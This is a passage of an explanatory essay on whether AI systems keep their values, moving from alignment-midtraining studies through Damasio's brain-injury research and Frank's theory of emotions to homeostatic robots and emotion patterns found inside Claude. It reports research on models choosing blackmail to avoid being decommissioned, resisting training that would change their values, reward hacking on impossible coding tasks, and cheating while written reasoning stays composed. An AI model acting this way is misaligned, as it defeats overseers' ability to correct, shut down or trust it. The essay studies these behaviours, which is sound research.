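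### How far do trained values carry over?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar approach. A model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs behaved worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after researchers trained it to reason. On more realistic tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as models trained on documents about badly behaved ones. OpenAI calls these early negative results and thinks other versions of the method might work better.

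The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it is hard to say why their results differ. OpenAI's results still show that a model can lose a tendency through training meant for something else. The goal-protection argument covers only changes that an agent can prevent, so developers can't rely on it to predict whether a value will last.

Early training can also influence the effect of later training, even when the model does not resist it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models could learn different values from the same examples if their documents had described different specifications.

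In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice data, since Kutasov and colleagues were looking for training that generalizes well and found failures along the way. But it suggests that such training is still not the norm.

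Lindsey's assessment is about how widely a value applies, not how long it lasts, but a value that applies narrowly can easily be mistaken for one that was lost. Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models to be harmless almost entirely on conversations in which they had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why the models misbehaved when they could send emails and act on their own. Training had never established the value in those situations, so the models had not lost it.

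### Acting to protect values

Arike and colleagues, discussing work from 2024, note that some models have acted without instruction to stop training from removing their existing values. Models differ in this, however, and later work by Kutasov and colleagues suggests that training can greatly reduce related misconduct, such as blackmail to avoid a shutdown.

This behaviour looks the most like goal protection of all the evidence, but it could still be a habit learned from fiction in which AIs resist being changed. One way to tell would be to vary how much a change would harm the model's values and whether resistance could prevent it. A model protecting its values should resist more when the harm is greater and give in when resistance is useless, while a model imitating fiction would have no particular reason to do either.

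The written reasoning of models that chose blackmail often resembles Omohundro and Bostrom's goal-protection argument. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' examples, a model prompted to serve American interests learned that an engineer was about to decommission it. It reasoned that it could not serve those interests once decommissioned, and decided to use the engineer's affair against him. But the goal came from the prompt, and pursuing it overrode the model's training against harming people.

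A model trained on the advice data considered the same plan and rejected it. It wrote that the conflict with its goals "doesn't give me license to resist" by unethical means, and accepted the company's decision. Its values were more stable because it was less inclined to protect the goal in its prompt.

But written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence of why a model acted. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Such a model might protect or abandon its values without writing down why.

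### If a model reconsiders its plan, will it reconsider its values?

A model working on a long task has to recognise when its approach is failing and try another. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, worried that this skill might eventually undermine a model's values. If Marta's lawsuit is going nowhere, she should look for a better way to clean up the river. But if she reviewed her aims as readily as her methods, she might give up on the river too. Similarly, a model could have values that last only because it never examines them, and lose them as it gets better at planning.

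Lucassen and colleagues tested two parts of this idea on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models quadratic equations and told them to start by factoring, which would not work, and to switch to the quadratic formula if necessary. They interrupted the models at intervals to ask whether a different approach would be better. GPT-4 answered yes more often shortly before it switched. GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern.

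Lucassen and colleagues also asked the models to choose between cards from the game Dominion, looking for circular preferences. GPT-4 had fewer than GPT-3.5, and it agreed to remove a cycle every time it was shown one in its own choices. They saw this as an early sign that more capable models might be quicker to revise unstable preferences, including the ones that keep them safe. But the cards matter only as a means of winning the game. A good player should be willing to change their mind about which card is better, and that willingness tells us little about whether they would stop wanting to win.

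Menon and colleagues have since tested something closer to revising a plan partway through a long task. The newer models they tested consistently identified when a temporary goal had ended and the main one applied again, though some didn't fully act on this. The main goal came from the models' instructions, so the experiment tested whether they could give up a means to that goal, without testing whether they would question the goal itself.

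*Teaching Claude Why* offers more direct evidence about values. When the trained model reconsidered its plan to blackmail the engineer, it appealed to its values to reject the plan, the opposite of what Lucassen and colleagues feared. This may depend on the model having learned why its values matter. Training on examples that mostly just showed an AI declining to misbehave reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, perhaps because the examples gave the model little to draw on when it reconsidered.

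## What does emotion do for human values that a goal alone does not?

Some of Bostrom's critics conclude that having a goal differs from being moved to act on it. A smoker can sincerely want to quit, know how to do it, and still light another cigarette. Conversely, a man caught up in a riot may feel driven to smash a window without having any aim in mind. A heat-seeking missile has a goal of a sort, but it would be odd to call it motivated. If a goal doesn't move an agent by itself, even a well-organised set of goals may not keep the agent's values in control of what it does, and emotion might supply what is missing.

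Bostrom's defenders, such as Häggström, reply that the agents they have in mind can't have a goal and fail to pursue it, because their goals are by definition whatever they act to achieve. For example, a chess program that has found the best move always plays it.

This definition implies that the smoker never had the goal of quitting, even though he bought nicotine patches and told his family he would quit. If he smokes nothing from Monday to Thursday and a whole packet on Friday, we could say that his goal was always to abstain until Friday and that his values were perfectly stable. Some utility function will fit whatever he does, so on this definition nobody ever gives in to temptation, and we can't use it to predict whether he will smoke next week.

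The definition works better as a description of one kind of agent, which engineers may be able to build. Zhou and Ackerman's language models don't seem to be this kind of agent, since they ranked outcomes consistently but didn't write better essays to bring about the ones they preferred. People aren't this kind of agent either, and some brain injuries greatly widen the gap between their goals and their actions.

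### Patients who know better

The neurologist Antonio Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. These patients keep their intelligence, memory, language and knowledge of social rules. But after the injury they begin to choose friends, partners and activities that lose them money and social standing.

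Damasio's best-known patient, Elliot, lost this region in an operation at 35. Until then, he had a family and a successful career in accounting. As Linquist and Bartol recount in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, he then lost his job because he was late and disorganised, lost his savings in a bad business partnership, and his marriage ended. He sometimes needed two hours to get ready for work. He would drive from restaurant to restaurant, comparing menus and seating plans, and still not choose one.

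Elliot did well on laboratory tests of social and moral reasoning. Asked how to convince a friend to watch a different television programme, he gave significantly more ideas than healthy people did, including getting rid of the television. He also foresaw more of the consequences of giving in to temptations, such as keeping an overpayment from a bank clerk. Another test described a psychiatrist who refused to treat the nightmares of a man who had killed his companion for food after a shipwreck. Elliot said the psychiatrist was wrong, because his duty was to treat patients and not to judge them.

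Elliot's answers show that he knew what people ought to do, but they don't show whether he cared. He may have kept his values and lost the ability to act on them, or he may have stopped caring and only remembered what he used to think important. His emotions had become flat, which fits either explanation. Either way, his excellent reasoning did not prevent the problem.

### Damasio's explanation

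Damasio noticed that these patients showed little emotion in situations that would once have upset or pleased them. He proposed that bodily reactions, or the brain's simulations of them, normally help people decide by marking options as good or bad. He called these "somatic markers".

Suppose Marta once put off a sampling trip, missed a discharge from the factory, and felt sick when she found out. On Damasio's account, this would affect her later decisions as follows:

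1. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and the sick feeling.
2. When she is next tempted to put off a trip, the thought of what might happen reactivates the reaction. Her stomach may really tighten, or her brain may only simulate the change.
3. The reaction marks the option as bad. She may notice it as a feeling, or it may bias her without her noticing.
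4. She drops the option and thinks carefully about the ones that remain.

Without markers, all the options look much the same. A patient then has to compare them by logic alone, which is slow and prone to error, or choose more or less at random. Damasio thinks feelings help reasoning, rather than replace it, by narrowing the options to a manageable number.

### A card game with four decks

The Iowa gambling task, which Damasio's group designed to test such patients, gives each player $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards. Players take one card at a time from any deck and try to win as much as they can. They don't know that the game will end after 100 cards. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the original schedule of payments:

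| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The decks that pay more per card lose money overall. On average, a card from A or B returns (10 × 100 − 1,250) / 10 = −$25, and a card from C or D returns (10 × 50 − 250) / 10 = $25.

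Damasio reports that 44 healthy players tried all the decks and settled on the good ones about halfway through. Six patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring the bad decks until they had lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Healthy players and patients both reacted after winning or losing money. Healthy players also began to react in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and this reaction grew as the game went on. The patients never developed this early reaction, which Damasio interprets as an alarm.

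To test whether the patients were too drawn to large rewards, the Iowa group tried a version in which the good decks had large immediate penalties and even larger rewards later. The patients did badly at this too, so neither attraction to reward nor indifference to punishment seems to explain their choices.

*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), from the Iowa group, describes an experiment in which ten healthy players and six patients were stopped at intervals during a card game and asked what they understood about it. Healthy players started to favour the good decks, and to sweat before choosing from the bad ones, before they could say which were which. Three of the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. These patients are the clearest experimental example of people who know what would serve their goal and don't do it, though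 the sample is very small.

### What the players knew

The Iowa researchers had asked players broad questions, such as what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that people knew more than such questions would reveal. They asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the deck they would choose if they could use only one. Another 20 students got the original questions and played about equally well.

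After only 20 cards, most of the students who got the detailed questions could pick one of the two decks that had paid best so far. Those who chose well nearly always knew enough about the payments to justify their choice. Students reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Maia and McClelland conclude that there is no need to assume unconscious markers, since players may sweat because they already know a deck is risky.

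Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that their hypothesis is about emotion, whether or not the player is aware of it. They also pointed out that knowledge can't explain why some patients identify the bad decks and still choose them. In their critical review, *The somatic marker hypothesis*, Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) consider this reply a retreat from the group's earlier emphasis on unconscious signals. But the reply does address the evidence that matters most for values, the patients' failure to act on what they know.

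Maia and McClelland explain that failure differently. The patients may form an early preference for the bad decks, which look good at first, and then have trouble dropping it. Deck B, for example, pays $100 a card for at least eight cards before its first penalty. When other researchers reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, patients played about as well as healthy people. In a simpler task, patients with similar damage could say that the rules had changed but did not change their behaviour.

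Bechara and colleagues answer that people need a signal to stop a habit, and that this signal is a somatic marker. That may be right, but people could also fail to stop because an ordinary mechanism for cancelling old habits isn't working, so the failure can't show that the missing signal is emotional.

The evidence about the body is also weak:

- **Loss of bodily reactions.** Dunn and colleagues discuss six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that stops the nerves from producing normal reactions such as changes in heart rate. They played better than healthy people. Patients with a severed spinal cord, which blocks much of the feedback from the body, played about as well as healthy people.
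- **Size of the stakes.** When researchers gave the good decks the larger wins and losses, players reacted more strongly before choosing from the good decks. The reaction may therefore reflect how much money is at stake and not whether the choice is bad.
- **Learning without the signal.** Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, found that players improved after they began to understand the game, with no corresponding difference in skin conductance between the decks. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, which used a game with changing odds, also failed to support the hypothesis.

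Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the brain simulates reactions the body no longer produces, or that signals from the body still reach the brain by another route. Dunn and colleagues note that such replies make the hypothesis very hard to disprove. They also note that around 20% of healthy adults play the game badly. Those adults presumably haven't ruined their lives as Elliot did, so the game may not measure what went wrong with him.

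### Noticing and acting

Linquist and Bartol count 38 versions of the somatic marker hypothesis, which differ in whether markers are necessary, whether they improve speed or accuracy, and at what stage of decision-making they work. They suggest that researchers have focused on the wrong stage. Most research has examined how people think of options and weigh them, but Elliot did this well in the laboratory. His trouble may have come earlier, in noticing that he had a decision to make, or later, in carrying it out.

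In one experiment, patients with ventromedial damage showed no skin response when they looked silently at pictures of car crashes and nudes, but responded normally when they described the pictures aloud. So they could still react emotionally, but seeing something was not enough to trigger the reaction. In the laboratory, a researcher tells Elliot what the problem is and waits for an answer, whereas at home he has to recognise for himself that it is time to leave for work.

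Early reports also say that nothing propelled Elliot to wash, eat or go to work in the morning. It was as if he "forgot to remember" his goals. This fits a failure to notice decisions or to act on them, and someone with such a failure could keep a value for years without it having any effect.

This interpretation depends heavily on evidence from one man, and the reports about him conflict. In one, he answered moral dilemmas "without hesitation", but in another he was reluctant to choose and needed prompting. Linquist and Bartol therefore present the interpretation as a possibility that deserves better experiments.

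### Interrupting a busy mind

Long before Damasio's hypothesis, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1967) had linked emotion to attention. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, he considered a mind that has many needs but works on roughly one thing at a time. It can take up its goals in turn, working on each until the result is good enough. But some needs can't wait, so it also requires a mechanism that detects urgent matters in the background and interrupts whatever the mind is doing. Simon argued that emotion is closely connected with this mechanism. Loud noises and other sudden events can trigger it, as can bodily needs and disturbing thoughts or memories.

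Suppose Marta has 60 concerns, including the river, her children and her car, and needs a minute to check whether each one requires attention. Checking them all takes an hour, so if she did it every hour, she would never do anything else. Checking once a day would leave her time to work, but she might not learn about a discharge until a day later. With an interrupt, she can forget about the river while she writes a grant application, and stop writing when she sees dead fish float past the window.

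Interrupts help people act on their values because a person can't keep everything they care about in mind. Marta still cares about the river while she is writing, but that concern can't affect what she does until something reminds her of it. Her alarm at the dead fish reminds her quickly and makes it hard to go back to the application.

The alarm can do all this without feeling like anything, just as a smoke detector interrupts people without being afraid. Simon meant his theory to apply to information-processing systems in general. Agents need interrupts because their attention is limited, so the realistic agent of Theorem 16, which compares all its options at every step, would have no use for them. Marta's telephone also interrupts her, usually about unimportant things, and interrupts in general can distract an agent from its values as easily as remind it of them, depending on what sets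 them off.

### Promises that calculation would break

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank looks at situations in which people do worse because others know they will always do what benefits them most at the time. Suppose Smith wants to steal a $200 briefcase from Jones. Jones could get it back by going to court, but he would lose $300 in earnings, leaving him $100 worse off than if he let the matter drop. If Smith knows that Jones only weighs costs and benefits, he can safely take the briefcase.

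Now suppose everyone knows that Jones becomes furious when people steal from him and will go to court whatever it costs. Smith leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones keeps it without paying anything. Jones's anger would make him act against his financial interest after a theft, but because people know this, they are less likely to steal from him.

Guilt can do the same for promises. Two people who want to start a business could each cheat without being caught, so neither should trust a partner who considers only their own gain. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating is a better partner and will get more offers, but only if others can recognise such people. Frank argues that they often can, because blushing and changes in the voice are hard to fake. If cheats could easily fake these signs, the signs wouldn't help anyone identify honest partners.

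Frank also thinks that guilt helps people with temptation, because they feel it at the moment they are tempted. Suppose the factory's manager will offer Marta a bribe on Friday, worth 40 to her, to lose a sample. If she refuses, an honest report will appear on Monday, worth 100. Like many people, she gives far too much weight to whatever is closest, and we can represent this by dividing each value by 1 plus the number of days she has to wait:

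| | Bribe on Friday | Honest report on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Judged on Tuesday | 40 / 4 = 10 | 100 / 7 ≈ 14 |
| Judged on Friday | 40 / 1 = 40 | 100 / 4 = 25 |

On Tuesday she intends to refuse the bribe, but on Friday she wants the money. If taking it would also make her feel guilty immediately, and the guilt counts as −20, the bribe is worth only 20 on Friday and she refuses it.

An agent that discounts the future at a constant rate, as Everitt and colleagues' agents do, doesn't have this problem. With γ at 0.9 per day, the report is worth more than the bribe both on Tuesday (about 53 to 29) and on Friday (about 73 to 40). In this example, guilt corrects a fault in how people weigh the future, and an agent without the fault wouldn't need the correction. Patients with ventromedial damage may have a worse version of this fault. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal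 and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* cites studies of how people value delayed rewards as further evidence that these patients decide shortsightedly.

The briefcase problem is different because even an ideal calculator can face it, but the calculator could solve it without emotion. Jones could sign a contract that fines him if he doesn't prosecute, and the AI in Miller and colleagues' blackmail case rewrites its utility function. Frank's theory explains why evolution might have given people anger and guilt, which they can't easily switch off. Another agent could get the same advantage from any commitment that others can check and that it can't easily undo.

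### When emotion works against a value

The same emotions can lead people away from what they value. Jones's anger protects his briefcase if Smith knows about it, but otherwise costs him $100. If Jones has only left the briefcase on a train, his anger may lead him to accuse an innocent colleague. Marta may stay silent about a discharge because she fears losing her job, though she cares about the river as much as ever.

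Damasio acknowledges in *Why Your Biology Runs on Feelings* that feelings "assist or undermine our best intentions". Bechara and colleagues say that patients with ventromedial damage make better decisions than healthy people in certain tasks.

In one such experiment, published by Baba Shiv and colleagues in 2005, people had 20 chances to bet $1 on a coin toss. They lost the dollar on heads and got $2.50 back on tails, so each bet returned $1.25 on average, and the best way to make money was to bet every time. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, bet in about 84% of rounds, while healthy people bet in only about 58%. Healthy people wanted the money as much as anyone, but they often stopped betting after a loss because they feared losing more.

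Emotion can also change what a person values, as when Bostrom's reluctant parent comes to love the child. Ten years of anxiety at the factory might instead weaken Marta's concern for the river, if she learns to avoid thinking about it because it makes her miserable. Whether an emotion keeps a value in place depends on what the emotion is about and when it arises. For example, Marta's guilt about taking the bribe supports her concern for the river, while her dread of the manager undermines it.

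### From human brains to other agents

The patients are good evidence that people need more than sound reasoning and a correct understanding of what matters. Elliot had both, and his life still fell apart. The patients are weaker evidence that what they lacked was emotion, because the damaged region also helps people drop old habits, and an operation there affects both functions. Still, emotion probably affects how people keep their values, since guilt, alarm and fear often change what they do.

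Brain damage can show what a human brain relies on, but it doesn't show that every agent needs emotion. Similarly, cutting the fuel line stops a petrol car, but this doesn't show that an electric car needs petrol. Damasio suspects that evolution adapted a mechanism for basic survival to social and intellectual decisions, and he grants that nature "could have evolved in another way and not stumbled upon feelings".

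But Elliot isn't evidence that goals alone are enough, either, because he never had a single utility function that selected all his actions, before or after his surgery. He lost part of the system that had connected his values to his behaviour, and nothing replaced it. An engineer building an agent without emotion has to supply that connection in some other way.

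## Do learned systems need something like emotion to regulate themselves?

Engineers usually give a machine its goals. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose robots whose most basic goal would instead come from the need to look after their own vulnerable bodies. Their model is homeostasis, the process by which living things keep their temperature, chemistry and other internal conditions within survivable limits. They argue that in creatures with minds, feelings express how well this process is going and help to regulate behaviour.

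A metal robot with a reliable power supply has little to protect. Man and Damasio would build robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut in its skin and start to repair it. It would also learn to connect events outside its body with changes inside. Suppose such a robot collects samples from Marta's river. After acid from the factory blisters its skin a few times, it might learn to avoid the outfall, even though nobody gave it a rule about acid. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes Man and Damasio as saying that a robot's basic goals and values would be "organically discovered" in this way.

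Nobody could easily talk the robot out of avoiding acid, because acid would keep hurting it. But the robot would be protecting its own skin. If it got a tougher skin or moved to a cleaner river, it would no longer have a reason to care what the factory did to Marta's river.

### Does self-maintenance lead to care?

Man and Damasio foresee this problem. According to Science News, they think a robot with feelings would be safe if it could also share the feelings of others, and they suggest two rules for robots: feel good, and feel empathy. That leaves open where the empathy would come from. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, a paper that Damasio co-wrote, try to derive it from self-maintenance:

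1. An agent that can break down or die has to keep itself going.
2. To do this for long in an unpredictable world, it should keep many future options open and stay able to choose among them.
3. Other agents can increase or reduce its options.
4. Helping reliable partners therefore often protects its own future.
5. An agent with imperfect control over its own body has no sharp boundary between itself and the world, so it may come to include such partners in what it maintains.

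The fourth step makes care depend on the partner's usefulness. An agent that could manage alone, or that found a better partner, would lose that reason to help. The fifth step is supposed to turn useful partners into something the agent cares about directly, but that step also starts from their reliability.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether self-maintaining agents learn to help. In their simplest simulation, each of two agents has either high or low energy. One of them controls the food and can eat it or pass it to its partner. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy at each step unless it is fed. Each agent has a "drive", a number that measures how far it is from its preferred state, and it earns reward by reducing this number:

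reward = β × (drive before − drive after),

where β is a positive constant. High energy gives a drive of −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05, and low energy gives −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00.

Suppose the agent with the food has high energy and its partner has low energy. If it eats, its own drive stays at 0.05. If it passes the food, its expected drive is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00 ≈ 0.35, so an agent that looks after only itself should eat. Yoshida and Man then added half the partner's drive to the agent's own:

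| What the agent tries to reduce | Expected drive if it eats | Expected drive if it passes the food |
|---|---|---|
| Its own drive | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Its own drive plus half its partner's | 1.55 | 0.37 |

When the two drives are coupled, passing the food is better. Trained agents with only their own drive rarely shared, even when they could see their partner's energy. Agents with coupled drives shared, and both partners survived much longer.

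Uncoupled agents also failed to help in a version where both could move, but an accident could immobilize either one, and then only its partner could feed it. Each agent therefore had something to gain from a healthy partner, as Christov-Moore and colleagues' fourth step requires. These are small simulations, and agents with longer lives and better models of each other might learn more. But in these experiments benevolence came from the weight of 0.5, which the researchers chose, and adding that weight changed the agent's goals.

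Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. In their design, when an agent keeps predicting that its condition will get worse, the resulting "stress" signals that its behaviour or its model of the world needs revision. They note that severe stress in animals can make both more open to change. An agent built like this would revise itself most when things were going badly, so its values would stay stable only if they were excluded from revision.

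### Zare's conditions for lasting character

A vulnerable body gives an agent something at stake from moment to moment. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that lasting character needs more. Zare defines character as a stable and integrated set of emotional dispositions, which may be good, bad or neutral. The idea comes from Aristotle, who distinguished people who do the right thing against their desires from people whose desires agree with it. Marta may long for the manager's money as she posts the sample to the laboratory, or she may not. Someone who only sees her post it can't tell which is true, but the difference might matter if the manager doubles his offer.

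Zare sets three conditions for character in an artificial system:

- **Bodily regulation.** Some internal variable has to affect whether the system can go on working, and has to shape what it does. A battery could meet this condition. A model can ignore a sentence saying that the battery is low, but a flat battery stops the machine whatever anyone writes.
- **Continuity over time.** Past events have to change how the system evaluates new ones. A log that it can search is not enough. Marta doesn't look up the manager's bribe before deciding whether to trust him.
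- **A self-model tied to values.** The system has to keep track of its own abilities, history and commitments, and its values have to belong to this picture of itself. Values that a new prompt can replace do not count.

Zare thinks these conditions are jointly sufficient and argues that each is necessary, but doesn't claim to prove that no other design could work. Zare also thinks current language models have emotion concepts that influence their behaviour but meet none of the three conditions.

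Zare also proposes three tests. One of them, the grounding test, compares a real threat with a described one. Researchers could give an agent a fixed number of tool calls and cut it off once it has used them, then repeat the task with a limit that exists only in the prompt. If the agent has states grounded in its own condition, the real limit should reorganise its planning in a way the described limit does not.

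In the perturbation-and-release test, researchers would push a model's internal activity off course, hold it there for a while and then release it. They would check whether the model returned to appropriate behaviour in new situations that did not repeat its original instructions. They would also need to compare the model with a system that behaves equally well in ordinary tests but learned to do so in another way, such as by following a prompt. If both recovered identically, the test would not have distinguished a lasting disposition from mere compliance.

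The longitudinal test would follow an agent with a body and a memory through a series of experiences. Researchers would then withhold the record of those experiences and look for changes in how the agent judged new cases with the same moral structure.

Perturbation and release is close to a direct test of value stability because it measures whether a system's behavior recovers after interference. But Zare points out that a vicious disposition may recover as reliably as a virtuous one. Zare also grants that a self-preserving system can be dangerous, and that bodily regulation makes an emotion the agent's own without making the agent's values good.

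### Can a controller do the job?

A system could pass the perturbation test without having a body or an emotion. In the 1950s, the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had a machine, the homeostat, that restored its own stability after a disturbance. Yoshida and Man's agents regulate themselves by subtracting one number from another, and a thermostat regulates temperature with an even simpler mechanism. None of these examples gives us any reason to think the machine feels something.

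A controller could also help keep an agent's values stable. Suppose a program runs the sluice gates on Marta's river, and its engineers store its answers to 100 test questions about floods, fish and pollution. Every night the program answers the questions again. If more than five answers have changed, it reloads the last version of itself that passed. Tětek and colleagues' result suggests that imperfect agents need a way to detect and undo bad changes, and this check provides one. The check runs on a schedule, so it doesn't set priorities or interrupt plans as emotions do.

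The program could still do harm between checks. It might open the wrong gate at noon under the pressure of a particular situation, then pass its test at midnight because its stored values had not changed. An agent with limited time may need a faster signal, which is why Simon linked emotion with interrupts.

*Emotions in Artificial Intelligence* (Borotschnig, 2025) describes how a simple machine could produce something like emotion. The machine would store an emotional label with each event in its memory. When a new situation resembled an old one, it would reuse the old label, combine it with signals about its current needs, and favour some actions over others. It could then react without working out the consequences of every option. Borotschnig argues that the design is too simple for the machine to be aware of its emotional states.

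Borotschnig's machine has functional emotion but, if he is right, does not feel it. So the need for quick regulation is at most an argument for affect-like regulation. Whether a learned system needs even that is partly an empirical question, and researchers can now study it in language models, which already contain something similar.

### Finding 171 emotion concepts in a language model

Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character experienced the emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They fed all 205,200 stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity as long lists of numbers.

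To find the pattern for an emotion, they averaged the activity over that emotion's stories, starting at the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions:

pattern for desperation = average over desperate stories − average over all emotions.

Suppose the model's activity consisted of only two numbers. If it averaged (5, 2) on desperate stories and (3, 2) across all emotions, the pattern for desperation would be the difference, (2, 0). Sofroniew and colleagues also removed from each pattern the main directions in which activity varied on emotionally neutral text, since these might have nothing to do with emotion. To steer the model, they added a multiple of the pattern to its activity while it worked.

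The patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking a painkiller and asked for more. The researchers changed only the dose. When it was dangerous, the pattern for terror was stronger in the later stages of the model's processing, even though the user sounded cheerful. The patterns are also arranged somewhat as people arrange emotions. The main way they differ from one another has a correlation of 0.81 with how pleasant people say each emotion is.

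The experiment on the model's choices between 64 activities covered 35 emotions. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern made activities more attractive to the model, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern made them less so. Patterns that were more active on the activities the model already preferred also did more to raise an activity's rating when strengthened (a correlation of 0.85). This suggests that the patterns contribute to the model's choices rather than merely accompany them.

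### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the patterns affect misconduct using fictional scenarios in which the model works as an email assistant, learns that another system will soon replace it, and finds compromising information about the executive in charge. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of test runs, though the released version rarely does. The pattern for desperation grew stronger as the model considered how little time it had left and decided on blackmail.

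Strengthening desperation made blackmail more common, and strengthening calm made it less common. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened desperation and suppressed calm, and fell to 0% when they did the opposite. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* describes a similar effect in a much smaller model, Gemma 3 12B.

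Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but strong anger led the model to reveal the secret to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret as blackmail. Weakening the pattern for nervousness also increased blackmail, perhaps because nervousness had been restraining the model.

Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Desperation grew stronger after each failed attempt, peaked as the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem, and subsided once the shortcut had passed. Strengthening desperation made such cheating, known as reward hacking, more common, and strengthening calm made it less common. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson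 and colleagues, 2026) reports that strengthening desperation raised the rate of reward hacking from 5% to 70%.

When the researchers weakened calm, the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened desperation, it cheated just as much, but its written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical, so a supervisor who read only the text would have seen no sign of emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the patterns directly. They also warn that training a model not to express emotion might teach it to hide the patterns without removing them.

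Jhaveri and colleagues use these results to argue against the view that goals alone explain misconduct. If the model blackmails to survive, the blackmail rate should depend on its goals and its understanding of the situation. They say steering it towards desperation changes neither, yet the rate more than triples.

A defender of goal-based explanations could reply that the steering does change the model's understanding. A model with more activity for "desperate" may in effect believe that things are worse than they are, just as Marta might break into the factory if she wrongly believed that it was about to poison the town. But this would not easily explain an experiment by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, which Jhaveri and colleagues cite. Steering several models along a direction associated with pain raised the rate of harmful choices from 0–4% to 25–75%, even when the harmful option offered the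 model nothing. A similar amount of steering towards fear had no such effect. It is also hard to explain why the angry model gave away its secret if it had the same goal and only a gloomier view of its prospects.

### Is there a lasting mood?

A person's desperation often lasts for hours, but the emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are mostly local, meaning they reflect the emotion most relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, the patterns reflect her emotions, and they may go back to reflecting Claude's own role when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that persisted in the model's activity, although the model can recover what was going on by looking back at earlier parts of the conversation.

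That ability can give a brief state lasting effects. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had seven open-weight models describe two "zones" with meaningless names, such as K7 and M2, six times each. They then had each model reprocess the same text, steering it towards a positive or negative state only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would rather continue in.

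The text in the model's context was the same regardless of the steering. Only the cache differed, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to process earlier text again. In five of the seven models, more positive steering still made the model more likely to choose that zone, and more negative steering made it less likely.

So an emotion-like state can leave a trace that affects later choices without appearing in the text. But the trace may not be much like a mood. It had about the same effect when the passages described somebody else's visit to the zone, and it changed the models' predictions about what a third person would choose. The models seem to have stored whether the zone was good or bad, rather than how they had felt in it.

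### Emotions or concepts of emotions?

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross deny that results like Sofroniew and colleagues' show functional emotions. In their view, emotions function to interpret situations in light of what matters to the individual and to reorganise how the mind works in response. When Marta sees the dead fish, her attention narrows to the water, she decides faster, she remembers the scene better and she becomes readier to act. They count these changes as part of the emotion, not just its results. They do not base their objection on the model's lack of a body or conscious feelings.

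They grant that Claude interprets situations to some extent. But they think a consistent pattern for each emotion looks more like knowledge of a concept than like an emotion, since in brain studies, human emotions vary widely between occasions and between people. They also see no reorganisation of the model's processing, because it goes through the same fixed steps to produce each word, and the pattern for desperation influences the result as any other feature of the context would. They would change their minds if researchers found that such patterns produced sustained changes across several kinds of processing, such as attention, speed and readiness to respond in certain ways.

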